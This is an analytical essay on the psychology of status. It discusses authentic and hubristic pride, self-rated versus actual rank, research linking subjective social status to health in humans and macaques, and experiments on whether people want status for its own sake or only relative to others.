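| Students, rank rated by themselves | Hubristic | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Students, rank rated by themselves | Authentic | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Athletes, rank rated by teammates | Hubristic | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| Athletes, rank rated by teammates | Authentic | 0.01 | 0.33 |

The figures for students are correlations and those for athletes are regression coefficients, so their sizes are not directly comparable. Both studies show the same pattern, though, and it is clearer among the athletes. Teammates supplied the ratings in the athlete study, so it connects a feeling with actual rank. The evidence for the link between authentic pride and prestige is the weaker of the two, since chance alone would produce an association that strong about three times in a hundred.

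The results for self-esteem suggest how much self-ratings can inflate such correlations. Self-esteem, adjusted for narcissism, correlated with prestige at 0.45 when students rated their own prestige but only 0.24 when teammates rated it. The samples differed in other ways too, but we would expect a drop if some students rate themselves highly on everything.

Cheng and colleagues also conclude that narcissists sometimes think they have prestige when their peers disagree. Their figures hardly support this. Narcissism, adjusted for self-esteem, correlated with prestige at 0.15 among the students and 0.17 among the athletes. Only the first correlation was statistically significant, but that is because the first study had twice as many people.

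### How success leads to pride

Children show pride from about age two and a half or three, when they succeed at something difficult but not at something easy. Adults show it in a recognisable way: they expand the chest, tilt the head slightly back, smile slightly, and raise their arms or put their hands on their hips. Tracy and the psychologist David Matsumoto found that Olympic judo competitors from 30 countries did this after winning a match, as did blind Paralympic athletes, including some blind from birth who could not have learned it by watching others.

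A judo champion gains respect as well as a medal, so these results do not show whether pride follows the success or the rise in rank. The two are slightly easier to separate in training runs, because few people watch them. In research that Tracy and colleagues describe, long-distance runners felt prouder after a month in which their training had gone well. Runners whose training had gone badly felt less pride and were more likely to plan changes to it. Students who felt little pride after a poor exam result also planned to study differently, and these plans predicted better grades in the next exam. Only authentic pride had these effects.

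Pride can respond to progress towards a goal. Such pride usually rises with prestige too, because groups tend to respect people who do difficult things well, but a runner can be proud of a faster time that nobody else knows about.

### How pride can lead to rank

Observers automatically associate displays of pride with high status, even when the person's clothes suggest the opposite. Villagers on a remote Fijian island made the same association, although their customs discourage showing off. Displays of pride had a weaker effect when researchers asked people for a considered judgement, so they may matter most for first impressions.

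The pride display seems to suggest prestige more than dominance. In one experiment, participants with money at stake were more likely to copy answers to hard trivia questions from people who looked proud than from people who looked happy, neutral or ashamed. In another study, researchers recorded groups working on a task and coded each member's behavior. The members whom others considered prestigious tended to expand their posture, tilt their heads up and smile slightly. The dominant ones also expanded their posture, but without the smile or upward tilt.

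A proud posture can mislead, like the other signs of confidence that groups rely on, and an actor can adopt one without feeling proud. To find out whether the feeling itself changes behaviour, researchers have to induce it, as Lisa Williams and David DeSteno did in two papers. In the 2008 paper, people made to feel proud of their success at a task persevered longer at similar tasks. In the 2009 paper, people made to feel proud behaved more like high-status members of a group, and others saw them as influential. Neither paper distinguished between authentic and hubristic pride, and Williams and DeSteno questioned that division, according to *Naturalism and the Tale of Two Facets* (2010).

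There is less evidence about what hubristic pride does. Tracy and Mercadante found that people prone to it were willing to lie about their score on an anagram task, but only when paired with someone who had just beaten them, not merely to impress people. This fits the idea that hubristic pride helps people defend their rank, although the researchers did not measure whether the lies made anyone more dominant.

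### How a feeling can create the rank it seems to report

If success raises pride and pride raises rank, each can feed the other. Mercadante, Witkower and Tracy call the relationship a feedback loop.

Suppose an architect gets an overgenerous review from a client, and her pride rises by one point. She presents her next design with more conviction, and her colleagues' respect for her rises by 0.4 points. If each extra point of respect raises her pride by half a point, she becomes 0.2 points prouder, and their respect rises by another 0.08 points. The gains shrink each time, but the undeserved review eventually does raise her colleagues' respect for her by half a point in total.

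With these invented numbers, the loop soon fades because each round produces only a fifth as much pride as the one before. If each round produced more pride than the last, respect would keep growing until something else stopped it, such as a failure in the person's work like a leaking roof.

The best attempt to observe the feedback loop between pride and rank followed more than 1,500 undergraduates, who reported their pride, dominance and prestige in the autumn and again four to six months later. Authentic pride in the autumn predicted gains in prestige by spring, and prestige predicted gains in authentic pride. Hubristic pride and dominance also predicted increases in each other. Authentic pride did not predict gains in dominance, nor did hubristic pride predict gains in prestige.

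But the students rated their own dominance and prestige, so the study is evidence of a loop between pride and felt rank, not necessarily between pride and actual rank. Tracy and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment has induced each kind of pride separately before a contest for rank and then checked whether people pursue prestige or dominance.

### Pride and what other people value

Pride would be a poor guide to earning respect if people felt it about things nobody else cared about. *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride* (Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people are proudest of what those around them value most. Across 16 countries, some participants rated how highly they would think of someone else for each of 25 acts and traits, and others rated how proud they would be if each were true of themselves.

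The two sets of ratings matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.82 within a country. UC Santa Barbara, where the research was based, describes this as people correctly predicting what their local population values. On that view, a potter deciding whether to spend a week on a difficult glaze can use the pride she expects to feel to estimate how much respect the pot will earn her.

Shared values could also explain these results, and more simply. People who grow up together tend to admire the same things, and someone who admires generosity will be proud of being generous without predicting anyone's reaction. Expected pride also correlated at 0.75 with the values of people in other countries, which suggests that much of the agreement concerned qualities people admire almost everywhere. A better test would use traits that a person values but her neighbours do not. If pride is a forecast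 of others' respect, she should expect to feel little pride in those traits.

The study also compares averages, so it shows that the people of a town are collectively good at knowing what the town admires, though one resident can still be badly wrong. Because participants imagined their pride, the results concern what people expect to feel, which may differ from what they feel in the actual situation.

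### What the hubristic scale measures

A manager who feels superior to everyone in his office may not think of himself as arrogant, because "arrogant" is a criticism. He could easily give himself the lowest score for "I feel stuck-up", while a more modest person who worries that she talked about her promotion for too long at dinner might give herself a higher one.

In *Conceptual and empirical challenges to the authentic versus hubristic model of pride* (2014), Colin Holbrook, Jared Piazza and Daniel Fessler argue that the hubristic scale measures whether people admit to having shown too much pride, not whether they feel proud. The model predicts that people who score high on this scale will credit their successes to their own ability. Across the paper's four studies, high scorers did not tend to do so. They were more likely to feel that they did not deserve the credit and to blame their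 failures on their own shortcomings. People with high scores for authentic pride credited their successes to ability as well as effort, which also contradicts the model.

*Further Challenges to the "Authentic"/"Hubristic" Model of Pride*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, responds to a defence of the scales and adds a new study. Crediting a success to natural ability produced authentic pride, while crediting it to outside causes raised scores on the hubristic scale. Some of the original evidence was also weak on this point. In an experiment by Tracy and Robins, described in the Penn State chapter, hubristic pride did not depend on whether people credited a success to a lasting or a temporary cause.

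Both sides can explain why people who score high on hubristic pride tend to have low self-esteem and feel ashamed. Tracy and colleagues suggest that some people use arrogance to defend themselves against shame. Holbrook and colleagues would expect the same correlation because people who think badly of themselves are more willing to call themselves smug. In their 2023 review, Tracy and colleagues call the question unresolved and say they do not know how studies could separate the two explanations.

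Leah Dickens, who had worked with Robins on the meta-analysis, and Brett Murphy joined the dispute that year, arguing that neither scale properly measures what the theory describes. They called for new scales with items taken from the theory. The scales' developers replied in *The Viability and Validity of the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* (2023) that the scales are valid and supported by a large body of research, but agreed that they could be improved.

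Translations of the pride scales have not settled whether the items in a group all describe a feeling or all describe a fault. *The German Standard and Short Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales* reports that the items again formed two groups, with the expected links to personality and status. *Pride and Social Status* dropped four of the 14 items from a Hungarian version, including "confident" and "smug", partly because of how they read. Items form a group when people answer them in similar ways, which could happen in either case.

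In *How do laypersons interpret the Authentic and Hubristic Pride Scales?*, Dickens, Murphy and Duong (2026) asked ordinary readers directly. Across three studies with 509 native English speakers, participants disagreed about what the hubristic scale measures. This is a problem because two people with the same score may have understood the questions differently.

The sports-team study still shows that men who described themselves as arrogant and conceited seemed dominant to their teammates. But if Holbrook and his co-authors are right, these men may simply have known how they came across, and the study would not show that feeling superior goes with dominance. The link between authentic pride and prestige is more secure, because few people doubt that feeling accomplished and successful is a form of pride. The objection there is mainly to the claim that this pride comes from effort rather than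 ability.

### Secret work, shared victories and undeserved prizes

Pride, felt status and actual rank usually rise together after a success, so it helps to look at cases in which they come apart.

A codebreaker who solves a cipher but can never tell anyone may still be very proud. Nobody respects her more, and she knows it, so neither her actual rank nor her felt status changes. Tracy and colleagues explain how she could feel proud anyway. Children first feel pride when parents and teachers praise them, and later feel it about the same kinds of achievement without praise. Sznycer and colleagues could add that people would admire her codebreaking if they knew about it. On either account, her pride is about what she did, and it would be a mistake to treat it as her estimate of her reputation.

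A football supporter's pride in his team's victory is harder to explain, since he did not play. Few people mentioned pride in others' achievements when Tracy and Robins asked them to describe a time they had felt proud. According to the Penn State chapter, 69 per cent described achievements at school or work, 18 per cent their own athletic successes, and only 1 per cent a family member's achievement. But people asked for one example will probably choose something they did themselves, so the figures do not show how often they feel proud of others.

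A supporter whose team wins may count the team as part of himself, and so see the victory as partly his. His rank among fellow supporters stays the same, because they all won. The team's standing against other teams has risen, and perhaps so has his standing with relatives who support the losing side. Tracy and colleagues regard pride in groups as largely unstudied. They suggest that, like personal pride, it might come in two kinds, with patriotism encouraging national achievements and nationalism encouraging attempts to dominate other countries.

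An undeserved prize can raise rank without raising pride. Suppose a chemist wins an award for a discovery that her assistant made, and only the two of them know. Her colleagues admire her more and she knows it, so her actual rank and her felt status both rise. If pride depends on crediting oneself with a success, she should feel little pride, and she may feel ashamed. She might also score higher on the hubristic pride scale, since Holbrook and his colleagues found that people who feel they don't deserve credit tend to score high on it.

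She would feel proud again if she forgot how the discovery was made, or persuaded herself that her advice had been the important part. The manager of the building-supplies office may have done something similar. His uncle gave him the job, but if he believes he earned it, he can be as proud of it as someone who actually earned theirs.

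## Felt rank, actual rank and health

Self-esteem and pride are feelings, so it is not very surprising that they follow what people believe about their standing. Illness is a harder test of whether felt and actual rank are the same thing. If people of equal actual rank differ in their risk of illness according to where they feel they stand, the two cannot be identical. The same is true if people who feel equal in rank differ in risk according to their actual rank.

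The test works only if researchers measure both felt and actual rank well. In most research on humans, they measure actual rank as socioeconomic status and felt rank by where people mark themselves on a picture of a ladder.

### The MacArthur ladder

*Turning their backs on the 'ladder of success'?* describes the MacArthur scale as a ten-rung ladder, with the people who have the most money and education and the best jobs at the top, and those who have the least money and education and the worst jobs or none at the bottom. Nancy Adler and her colleagues developed the scale in a research network that the MacArthur Foundation supported from 1996 to 2009.

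A second version asks people to compare themselves with others in their community, however they define it. Euteneuer, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) note in *How does subjective social status get under the skin?* that this version usually doesn't mention money, education or jobs, so people can think about respect instead.

People can rank themselves higher on one kind of status than on another. In *Socioeconomic position over the life-course and subjective social status*, a study of 1,258 Guatemalan adults, the median answer was the fifth rung on a ladder of respect in the community but only the third on a ladder of economic position. People who felt more respected were somewhat happier, and people who felt better off were less distressed, even after the researchers controlled for wealth, schooling and employment.

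### Health at the top and bottom of the ladder

Adler, Epel and colleagues (2000) published an early test of the ladder in *Relationship of subjective and objective social status with psychological and physiological functioning*. They studied 157 healthy white women, 59 of whom also took part in a laboratory stress study. The women's ladder positions predicted their health more consistently than objective status did. The health measures included self-rated health, heart rate, body fat distribution, time taken to fall asleep, and how well the stress hormone cortisol adjusted to repeated stress. Most of these links remained after the researchers controlled for objective status and a general tendency towards negative feelings. But the women differed only moderately in socioeconomic status, which makes it harder for income or education to predict health.

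Income mattered more in a companion study of a more diverse group of women. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2000) reports that felt status may have mattered more to self-rated health among white and Chinese American women. Among Latina and African American women, who had lower average incomes, household income was the most important influence. How a woman ranks herself may matter less to her health if she cannot afford to see a doctor.

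Adler and her colleagues also gave the ladder to almost 7,000 British civil servants. The Association for Psychological Science's *In Sickness or in Wealth* reports that those who placed themselves low had more angina, diabetes and depression, and that the men also had more respiratory illness. In 2005, Singh-Manoux, Marmot and Adler examined how health changed over three years. According to a summary in *Socioeconomic Status and Health-Compromising Behaviour*, people with higher status stayed as healthy or got healthier, while those with lower status did worse, but the pattern was statistically reliable only for felt status.

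*Subjective social status and health* (2018) combined 38 studies that used both ladders, with 142,836 participants in total. The table gives the average correlations between ladder position and better health.

| Outcome | Community ladder | Society ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Self-rated health | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Health behaviour | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Physical health | 0.05 | 0.04 |

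These correlations are reliable but small. A correlation of 0.05 accounts for a quarter of one per cent of the differences between people. Each ladder still predicted health when the researchers analysed both together and when they controlled for objective socioeconomic status. Standing among the people nearby is therefore independently linked to health, as it is to well-being.

### The cold-virus study

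Most early ladder studies measured status and health at the same time, and often relied on self-reported health. Cohen, Alper and colleagues (2008), in *Objective and Subjective Socioeconomic Status and Susceptibility to the Common Cold*, avoided both problems. They recruited 193 healthy adults aged 21 to 55, recorded their income and education, and asked them to place themselves on a nine-rung version of the society ladder. Some weeks later, they quarantined the volunteers and gave them nasal drops containing a cold or influenza virus.

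The researchers then checked for illness for five or six days. They weighed used tissues to measure mucus and timed how long a dye took to travel from the front of the nose to the back of the throat. To count as having a cold, a volunteer had to carry the virus and show at least one of these physical signs. The virus infected 157 people, and 62 of them developed colds.

Ladder position predicted who became ill, but income and education did not. The odds of a cold were 3.13 times as high in the lowest third of the ladder as in the highest third, and 2.28 times as high in the middle third. If 20 in 100 people in the highest third had caught colds, for example, about 44 in 100 in the lowest third would have. The estimate for the lowest third is rough, with a margin of error from 1.38 to 7.10. Controlling for income and education raised the estimate slightly, to 3.65.

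People low on the ladder were no more likely to become infected, but once infected they were more likely to develop a cold and produced more mucus. Smoking, drinking and exercise did not explain the difference. Sleep may explain some of it. When Cohen and colleagues controlled for how long and how well people slept, the link between ladder position and colds shrank by 28 per cent and was no longer reliable.

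Thompson, Naleway and colleagues, in *Subjective social status predicts wintertime febrile acute respiratory illness*, followed 1,719 health workers through a winter and found a link between felt status and feverish respiratory illness among the women. However, workers in different jobs may have met different numbers of sick people. Cohen and colleagues controlled for exposure by giving every participant a measured dose of virus in quarantine.

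### Mood, earlier illness and hidden wealth

Someone who feels gloomy may mark a low rung and also describe her health as poor, even if her rank and health are both average. This probably explains part of the evidence. In the 2018 meta-analysis, the correlations were largest for mental health and smallest for physical health, as we would expect if mood affects the answers. But Cohen and colleagues weighed their volunteers' used tissues, a measure of colds that gloom does not affect. They also phoned the volunteers on 14 evenings before the quarantine to ask about their mood. Neither mood nor self-esteem, optimism or extraversion accounted for the link between felt rank and colds.

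Illness can also lower felt rank. A man who gives up work because of heart disease may then place himself two rungs lower on the ladder, so a later survey would show low felt rank alongside illness even though the illness came first. This effect cannot explain the colds, because the volunteers were healthy when they marked the ladder. Euteneuer and colleagues cite other studies in which low felt status predicted later frailty, chronic conditions and death. These studies are somewhat weaker evidence, because people may feel the effects of a disease before anyone diagnoses it.

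The third alternative, that a ladder answer may include facts about a person's position that standard measures miss, is harder to rule out. Two teachers may have the same degree and salary, but one owns her house and the other is in debt. If the second marks a lower rung, her answer reflects her actual rank more accurately than her salary does. Cohen and colleagues add that people can also take account of their parents' status or the quality of their university when they choose a rung.

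People may also consider their future prospects when judging their rank. *Mid-life occupational grade and quality of life following retirement* cites research on the British civil servants in which how financially secure people felt about the next ten years was more closely related to their ladder position than to their job grade.

Controlling for income and education does not remove this problem. Suppose that true economic position correlates with health at 0.2, and that feelings about rank have no effect on health. Income and the ladder each correlate with true position at 0.7, and their errors are unrelated. Both will then correlate with health at 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2). In a regression that includes both, the ladder's standardized coefficient is still about 0.09, two-thirds of its original correlation. The ladder seems to have an effect beyond income only because it is a second imperfect measure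 of true economic position.

The cold study is open to this objection too. Income and education together explained only 2.7 per cent of the differences in ladder position among the volunteers. The sample was also unusual. Average household income was under $22,000, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that some educated people volunteered for nearly a week of quarantine, for $800, because their jobs and incomes did not match their education. Income did not predict colds in this group, but that is weak evidence about its effect on people in general.

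People's answers about their rank help predict their future health beyond what their income and education predict. The studies of illness do not show that feeling low in rank makes people ill.

### Changing felt rank in the laboratory

Experiments can change how people see their rank without changing their circumstances. Pieritz, Süssenbach and colleagues (2016), in *Subjective Social Status and Cardiovascular Reactivity*, randomly assigned people to social comparisons that made them feel high or low in status. Those who felt low showed a larger change in heart rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats.

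Other experiments have had mixed results. Petrova (2025), in *Your social status has a surprising influence on your biological stress responses*, describes a meta-analysis by Adrian Williams and colleagues of 25 experiments with 2,005 participants. On average, making people feel low in rank had almost no effect on their heart rate, blood pressure or cortisol. But in the seven experiments that used socioeconomic cues such as family income, parents' education or clothes, people who felt lower in rank had a stronger heart and blood-vessel response to a stressful task. Doing badly at a game or puzzle had no consistent effect.

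Williams and colleagues suggest that people take a lasting disadvantage in income or education more seriously than one poor score. That is plausible, but seven studies, mostly of white North American college students, are limited evidence. A brief change in heartbeat also does not show that heart disease will follow.

If low felt status harms health through constant stress, people who feel low in status should show signs of that stress in daily life. Euteneuer and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of felt status and stress biology outside such experiments and found inconsistent results. Some studies found unusual cortisol patterns in people with low felt status, but many found no link or a different one. None of the 17 studies of cortisol and related hormones measured both felt status and the hormones repeatedly over time.

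### Changing the rank of macaques

Researchers cannot assign people to a year of low rank, but they can assign captive monkeys, and they can measure a monkey's rank without relying on self-report. In *Social status alters immune regulation and response to infection in macaques* (2016), Snyder-Mackler, Sanz and colleagues formed nine groups of five female rhesus macaques by introducing the animals one at a time. Females who entered earlier tended to rank higher. After a year, the researchers put females from the same or neighbouring ranks together in new groups, so that some had to rise and others fall. A female's rank in the first year was almost unrelated to her rank in the second (a correlation of 0.06).

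The researchers took blood and measured how active each gene was in five kinds of immune cell. Rank had its largest effect in natural killer cells, which attack infected cells. It was associated with the activity of 1,676 genes in these cells, compared with 284 in helper T cells, which coordinate immune responses. Inflammatory genes in natural killer cells were more active in low-ranking females. For about 80 per cent of the rank-related genes in natural killer cells, rank had an effect in the same direction in both years, although the females' ranks had changed.

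Order of entry accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank in the first year and just under half in the second, so a female's temperament or health may also have mattered. But since most of the differences in gene activity followed the females' new ranks, fixed traits cannot be the main explanation.

Snyder-Mackler and colleagues also exposed blood samples to a bacterial molecule. Cells from low-ranking females had a stronger, more inflammatory response, while cells from high-ranking females had a more antiviral one.

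Low-ranking females received more harassment and less grooming. Differences in grooming statistically explained part of rank's effect on 33.4 per cent of rank-related genes in natural killer cells, while differences in harassment did so for 7.8 per cent. In helper T cells, grooming and harassment mattered about equally. A lack of friendly contact may therefore be at least as harmful as bullying.

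Rank can also affect how well a vaccine works. In a preprint, *Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*, Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used the same method with 47 females who had never been exposed to influenza. After a flu vaccine, the highest-ranking quarter had an antibody response about 1.5 times as strong as the lowest-ranking quarter. A second test of protective antibodies showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically reliable. A year later, the researchers rearranged the groups and gave a booster. The response depended on the rank a female had held at her first vaccination, not on her current rank.

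*Effects of Lifelong Low Social Status on Inflammatory Markers* followed 27 female macaques from infancy to adulthood and found no reliable difference between dominant and subordinate animals in baseline levels of inflammatory markers or cortisol. With so few animals, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

The experiments are strong evidence that rank itself can change the immune system, at least in female macaques. A macaque surely notices when others threaten her or refuse to groom her, and her body may be responding to that experience. But other animals' behaviour sets her rank, and the researchers measured the effects of rank without relying on how she perceived it.

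### When high rank is the stressful one

In *The Influence of Social Hierarchy on Primate Health* (2005), Robert Sapolsky concludes that which ranks are most stressed depends on how the species or population organises itself. Low-ranking animals are often more stressed. *Biology and Health Inequality* describes his research on wild olive baboons, in which subordinate males had more cortisol at rest and less of the protective kind of cholesterol. British civil servants in lower grades had the same cholesterol pattern. Baboons do not smoke or drink, so neither habit can explain the pattern in them.

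High rank can be stressful too. Princeton University's *High social rank comes at a price, researchers find* (2011) reports that alpha male baboons in the wild had higher stress hormone levels than the males just below them, even when the hierarchy was stable. CNPRC's *New research suggests that low social rank isn't as bad* describes macaques at a California primate centre, where high-ranking animals had more inflammation if their position was uncertain.

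The strictness of a hierarchy matters even within one species. In *Social correlates of the dominance rank and long-term cortisol levels*, subordinate adult male macaques had higher cortisol levels than dominant ones and suffered extreme aggression more often. Adolescent males had a looser hierarchy, and their rank was unrelated to cortisol or extreme aggression. We should therefore expect low rank to harm people more in a workplace where superiors can humiliate them than in a club where rank decides who speaks first.

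### Children with asthma who felt high in status

Cynthia Levine and her colleagues compared felt status with outside evidence in a study of children with asthma, presented at a conference in 2017. They asked 150 children, aged 9 to 17, to place themselves on a ladder representing status among their peers at school. The children also talked about their relationships in an interview, and outside coders judged from their answers how well they got on with their peers.

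The researchers then stimulated immune cells from the children's blood and measured cytokines, signalling molecules that in this case indicate more severe asthma attacks. Among children with good peer relationships, those who felt higher in status produced less of these cytokines, but among children with poor relationships, they produced more.

Neither felt status nor real relationships alone can explain the results. A high rung did not consistently go with less inflammation across the two groups, and ladder ratings were still linked to inflammation among children who got on equally well with their peers. Levine suggests that feeling high in status may be unhealthy when it conflicts with other evidence about a person's relationships.

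Levine's summary gives no effect sizes, and the study was correlational, so the result is promising but not established. The coders also heard only from the children and judged their relationships rather than their rank. A boy who frightens his classmates may get on badly with them and still be right that he ranks high. To find out which children had misjudged their standing, researchers would need to ask their classmates which children they respect and which they fear.

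## Whether people want status for its own sake

Status can affect how people feel even if they don't want it for its own sake. A junior doctor may want her colleagues' respect because it brings her interesting cases, a better salary and company at lunch. She wants respect at least partly for its own sake if she would still care about it when she could have all of these without it, and only as a means if she wouldn't.

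Psychologists disagree about whether people more often want status for its own sake or for what it brings them. In 1943, Abraham Maslow wrote of an innate desire for reputation and prestige, but several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Anderson and colleagues tried to settle the question in a 2015 review. They define status as respect, admiration and deference that others give freely, which rules out obedience based on fear, so their review does not show whether some people enjoy being feared.

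### Four tests of a fundamental motive

Anderson and colleagues call a motive fundamental if it meets four conditions. Satisfying it must affect long-term well-being and health, not only give brief pleasure. It must guide many kinds of thought, feeling and behaviour. People must pursue it as an end, not as a by-product of some other motive. A child's desire for ice cream fails this condition because it is one form of a more basic hunger. Finally, the motive must appear across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, although it can be stronger in some people than others.

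For long-term effects, the review draws on studies of well-being, self-esteem and health like those in earlier sections. The largest, by Tay and Diener in 2011, covered more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. Feeling respected predicted people's positive and negative feelings better than having any other need in the study met. But the measure of respect combined two questions, one about being treated with respect and one about being proud of something, and people can be proud of things nobody else knows about.

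There is plenty of evidence that people pursue status. They give more to a group when others can see their contributions. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a grander job title, such as "data storage specialist" instead of "file clerk". People also react strongly when they might lose status. Wilson and Daly's 1985 study of homicides in Detroit found that killings between men most often began with a threat to someone's status, such as an argument over a pool table. In Dickerson and Kemeny's review of 208 stress experiments, tasks that exposed people to others' judgement raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks that did not.

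There is less evidence that the desire for status is universal. Anderson and colleagues found few consistent differences between men and women, but they acknowledge that there is little cross-cultural research. They also point out that people who share a motive can act on it differently. When researchers asked people how they earned respect at work, Americans more often described trying to seem competent, while Latin Americans more often described trying to seem warm.

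### How much of the evidence is about feeling respected

Many of the studies in the review measured felt status. Anderson and colleagues defend this by pointing out that people's ratings of their own status correlated with their peers' ratings at about 0.5, and that peers agreed with one another no more closely than that.

This makes a self-rating about as good as one colleague's opinion, but with a correlation of 0.5, people can still be quite wrong about their standing. The review's evidence on well-being therefore cannot show whether people want others' respect or the belief that they have it.

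The studies of behaviour are less open to this problem, because researchers can observe what people do to gain status. But someone who gives more in public could want either others' respect or the pleasure of feeling respected.

### Separating status from what it brings

Anderson and colleagues test only one alternative to the idea that people want status for its own sake. Mark Leary and others had earlier proposed this alternative, that people seek status to meet a need to belong, which means being liked and accepted.

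The best evidence against this proposal is that people seek status in ways that do little to make others like them. In a 1986 experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord, participants trying to be liked agreed with their partner, nodded and paid compliments. Those trying to seem competent avoided paying compliments, and their partners did not come to like them more. Other studies found that people who cared more about status asked for less help, although asking someone for a favour can make that person like you.

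The evidence from well-being is weaker. Anderson and colleagues write that status predicted well-being in every study that controlled for acceptance, but this shows only that people gain something from status besides acceptance.

The review does not show that people want status for its own sake, because status also brings influence, opportunities and favours, and the review does not control for all of these. Similarly, if tenants want money only to pay their rent, those with more money will still be happier than others with just as many friends, so controlling for friendship will not remove the link between money and happiness. The office workers who preferred a better title to a pay rise may have expected the title to help them get their next job.

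A better test is whether people still pursue status when it brings no other benefits. *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* reports an experiment in which participants did a real task for a flat wage, so ranking higher earned them no extra money. They worked harder when they learned how their performance compared with others'. Some paid to sabotage other people's output or to inflate their own results.

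In *Status as a Valued Resource*, Huberman, Loch and Önçüler had participants compete for an all-or-nothing prize in a two-stage game. They concluded that people value status for its own sake. According to Anderson and colleagues, participants in five countries gave up some of their potential winnings for status, which in this game meant applause. The amount they gave up varied by country.

These experiments make it hard to argue that people want status only for money, but they do not exclude every other reason. The people in the flat-wage experiment may have enjoyed winning, or wanted to prove something to themselves, without caring whether anyone respected them. People may also have learned to enjoy applause because it usually leads to something good, and kept enjoying it when it led to nothing. If so, they would now want status for its own sake, but the desire would not be innate.

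People could want status for its own sake even if the desire evolved because respected people once got more food and help. A person who wants status today need not be thinking about those benefits.

### Enough respect or more than others

Someone who wants respect may want a good amount of it, at least as much as others have, or more than others have. Everyone in a group can have the first two at once, but not the third.

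In *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) tested which of these things people want. They recruited 230 undergraduates in groups of five and analysed the results for 226. Each student answered a personality questionnaire and took an emotion-recognition test, then saw invented scores for the other four members of the group and rated those members' status. The students did not see their own scores, so they had no reason to think the ratings they received were unfair. They believed the ratings would decide who led a later exercise.

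Each student then read that the group had given them a status of either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others had typically received either 4 or 6. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random. Afterwards, the students reported their emotions, satisfaction with life and self-esteem, and the researchers combined their answers into one score.

Students who were the only ones in their group with high status felt better than those in groups where everyone had high status, though chance would produce a gap that large about five times in a hundred. Students in groups where everyone had a status of 6 felt no better than those in groups where everyone had a 4. Anderson and Hildreth concluded that people care only about having more status than others.

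Anderson and Hildreth later published a fuller account, *Status and subjective well-being* (2024). Ynetnews' *How comparative social standing can boost our self-esteem* presents it as a new study, but the 2024 paper's first experiment has the same sample and design as the one in the 2016 paper, and the researchers collected the data in 2015. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence for that result. The later paper leaves self-esteem out of the well-being score, which makes the advantage of being alone at the top slightly clearer.

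The second experiment in the 2024 paper was new, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. They analysed data from 405 students. Half of the students first wrote about values that mattered to them. Earlier research suggested that this exercise, called self-affirmation, might make people less concerned with status. The other half wrote about why values they considered unimportant might matter to someone else. The table shows average well-being. Zero is roughly the average for the whole sample, and a typical student was about 0.6 points away from their group's mean.

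| Status in the false feedback | First experiment | Second experiment, no self-affirmation | Second experiment, after self-affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own 6, others 6 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Own 6, others 4 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Own 4, others 6 | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.39 |
| Own 4, others 4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Anderson and Hildreth again concluded that people want more status than others have. The table supports a narrower conclusion. The students clearly disliked being below everyone else, but there is little evidence that they enjoyed being above everyone else. Among students with a status of 4, those whose groupmates had a 6 felt worse than those whose groupmates also had a 4, by 0.41, 0.46 and 0.41 points in the three columns. Among students with a status of 6, being above the others raised well-being by 0.25 points in the first experiment. In the second experiment, it raised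 well-being by only 0.06 points without self-affirmation, and after self-affirmation, students above the others felt 0.16 points worse than those in groups where everyone had a 6. Neither difference in the second experiment was reliable.

After self-affirmation, students felt better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4, which is also evidence against the claim that people care only about relative status. But this one high average could be due to chance, because self-affirmation did not reliably change the overall effects of status.

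Another problem is that the ratings would supposedly decide who led the group. A student with the only 6 could expect to lead, unlike a student with the only 4. When everyone had the same rating, whether 4 or 6, each student had about a one-in-five chance of leading. This could explain why students in the all-4 and all-6 groups usually felt much the same. They may have cared more about leading, or about not being passed over, than about respect.

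Like the earlier false-feedback experiments, these changed only what students believed about their status. They are still better evidence of a causal effect than the earlier ladder experiment, in which people compared themselves with those at the top or bottom. Anderson and Hildreth report that a large replication across many laboratories did not reproduce the ladder experiment's effect and found a slight difference in the opposite direction.

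Other research also suggests that people care more about not being below others than about being above them. Tyler and Blader (2002) found that self-esteem depended on whether people felt respected in their group, but very little on whether they felt more respected than other members. Pettit, Yong and Spataro found that people would pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it.

On the other hand, gaining respect does not seem to reduce people's desire for it the way a large meal reduces hunger. When Blader and Chen told randomly chosen participants in a negotiation that people in their industry held them in high regard, those participants cared more than the rest about whether the other side showed them respect.

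### Choosing between two groups

*Striving for superiority* also includes an online survey of 715 people, who chose which of two imaginary groups they would rather join. In one version, they could have a status of 5 in a group where the others averaged 6, or 4.5 in a group where the others averaged 4. The second option gave them less status but put them above the others' average.

Economists measure such preferences with a degree of positionality, which runs from 0 for someone who cares only about their own level to 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares with others' levels. The degree at which a person would find the two groups equally attractive is:

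ln(4.5 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 6) = 0.26

Anyone who chooses the second group should therefore have a degree of at least 0.26. Other participants were given different numbers, which let the researchers estimate the average degree. According to *Striving for superiority*, people preferred having more status than others even if everyone then had less.

In the example, however, participants would rank below the others in the first group and above them in the second, so someone who only hates being at the bottom would make the same choice as someone who wants to be at the top. To separate these motives, researchers could offer a choice between a group in which everyone has a 5 and one in which the participant has a 4.5 and the others have a 4. The instructions also told participants that groups tend to ignore the wishes of people with low status, so some may have chosen the second group to make sure others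 listened to them.

### Why a group cannot all rise

A positional good is something people value for how their share compares with other people's. In surveys by Solnick and Hemenway, people often preferred to be more attractive than others, even if that meant being less attractive than they could have been. They cared much less about having more holiday time than others. Anderson and colleagues note that people tend to treat a good as positional if others can see it and take it as a sign of status.

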